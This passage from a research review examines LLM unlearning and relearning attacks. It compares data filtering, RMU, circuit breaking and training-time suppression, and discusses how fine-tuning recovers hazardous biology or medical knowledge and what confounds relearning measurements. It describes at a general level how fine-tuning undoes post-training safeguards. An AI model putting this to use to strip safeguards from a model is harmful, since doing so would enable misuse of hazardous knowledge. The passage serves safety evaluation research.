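*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery on held-out facts. In its main results, the methods had different accuracies before retraining, so the researchers added a comparison at points where two methods had nearly equal accuracy, and the improvement remained. Without such a comparison, a smaller rebound can mislead. A model that goes from 45% to 65% rebounds less than one that goes from 25% to 60%, but ends up with more of the knowledge.

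Other recent results are less encouraging. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before retraining tended to decline the most after it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood deliberate fine-tuning. The paper suggests that a company that keeps control of the weights could cheaply repeat the unlearning each time a customer fine-tunes the model. This wouldn't help once the weights are public.

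### Models that never saw the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They removed documents containing terms linked to these threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. The models trained on filtered data did about as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

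The filtered models substantially resisted subsequent fine-tuning on scientific text about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This experiment is better evidence about memory than the first. Wikipedia articles on other subjects can't have taught the models much about biological threats, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge.

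Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of what the models saw in pre-training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is a small amount in absolute terms. They think good data may be a greater obstacle than computing power, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, so resistance to relearning doesn't prevent every kind of misuse.

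Filtered models can serve as the baseline for computing something like Ebbinghaus's savings. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters. Both studies measured how much text on the subject a model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model. The table compares RMU with different kinds of filtering. The savings are 1 minus the amount of text the unlearned model needed divided by the amount the filtered model needed.

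| Study | Filtered model used as the baseline | Its cost relative to RMU | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Whole medical documents removed | 1.5 times | 0.33 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical words left in, but not used as training targets | 3 times | 0.67 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical words blanked out | 13 times | 0.92 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles removed | 6.5 times | 0.85 |
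| Shilov and colleagues | Medicine, chemistry and earth science also removed | 7.1 times | 0.86 |

The first three rows concern the same unlearned model, yet its savings range from a third to more than nine tenths, probably mainly because the filtered models used for comparison had different amounts of medical knowledge. Removing whole documents leaves medical passages in the documents that remain. Rathi and Radford estimate that the resulting model was as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power, and that the model with the words blanked out was only as good as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. A filter that misses medical text therefore makes the baseline too low and understates how much the unlearned model retained.

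In a few papers, researchers plot the unlearned model's relearning curve beside a baseline's. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the removed material, and the model unlearned with its best method stayed close to one trained only on the retained data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a new, randomly initialised model to imitate an unlearned one and used a model trained on filtered data as its "gold standard". Rathi and Radford say the new model can match one trained only on harmless data.

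### Slower than a model that never learned

Relearning speed doesn't measure only memory, because a model can be trained to relearn more slowly than one that never had the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained such models in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the pre-training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many tokens of medical articles their models with about 1 billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles.

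| Model | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 100,000 |
| Documents filtered, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Medical words filtered | 230,000 |
| Documents filtered, with suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

Relative to the model with filtered documents, the suppressed model's savings are about −19. Remembering nothing would give savings of zero, so the extra training it needed must come from something that makes the subject harder to learn. A worse starting point doesn't explain it either, because the model with RMU did worse on medical questions before retraining, yet the suppressed model needed nearly fourteen times as many tokens to catch up.

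The size of this advantage depends on the test. The suppressed model needed nine times as many tokens as the one with filtered words to reach the target loss on medical articles, but the two models had converged on medical questions by the end of the retraining. Glarou and Jaggi also note that 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training.

Slow relearning is useful in an open-weight model whatever its cause, because it makes misuse harder. It is much less useful as evidence that the model has forgotten. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes the delay in relearning as a measure of unlearning and presents a method designed to increase it. Slow relearning reveals less about what a model knows the more developers train for it.

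### What else changes the count

The learning rate can make a model look more resistant to fine-tuning than it is. Deeb and Roger examined a model other researchers had designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, chose the learning rate that gave each model the fastest recovery. This avoids favouring whichever model a single shared rate suits best.

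Absolute token counts can't be compared directly across studies. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed 100,000 tokens to match an unfiltered one, while Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model needed 92 million. Differences in subject, text, model and training settings could each account for part of the gap. The quality of the text matters too, and O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers don't understand well how the effort put into a dataset affects the result of fine-tuning on it.

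If the retraining text overlaps with the test, the model can learn the answers during retraining instead of recovering what it already knew. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that evaluations should add as little information to the model as possible. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) follows Deeb and Roger in leaving direct answers out of the retraining text. Overlap in form may also matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar syntax as a hidden reason that models recover knowledge after retraining on harmless text.

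Retraining data overlaps most with the removed knowledge when it is the removed item itself. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a memorised secret came back within one to three steps of training on it, and the paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. The step count alone doesn't justify this, since training directly on a short secret might teach it to any network in a few steps. A probe gave better evidence that the secret remained, because it still detected the memorisation perfectly after the edit. Fine-tuning for 50 steps on related text without the secret did not bring it back, so failing to recover knowledge this way doesn't show that it is gone.

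Retraining can also repair a model that unlearning has broken. In the TRIAGE study, one method damaged a 7-billion-parameter model so badly that its general accuracy fell to 26%. Retraining raised its accuracy on the removed subject by 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose, to 55%. Much of the apparent relearning was probably the model regaining its general ability to answer questions. The researchers could see this only because they had tested unrelated knowledge before and after retraining.
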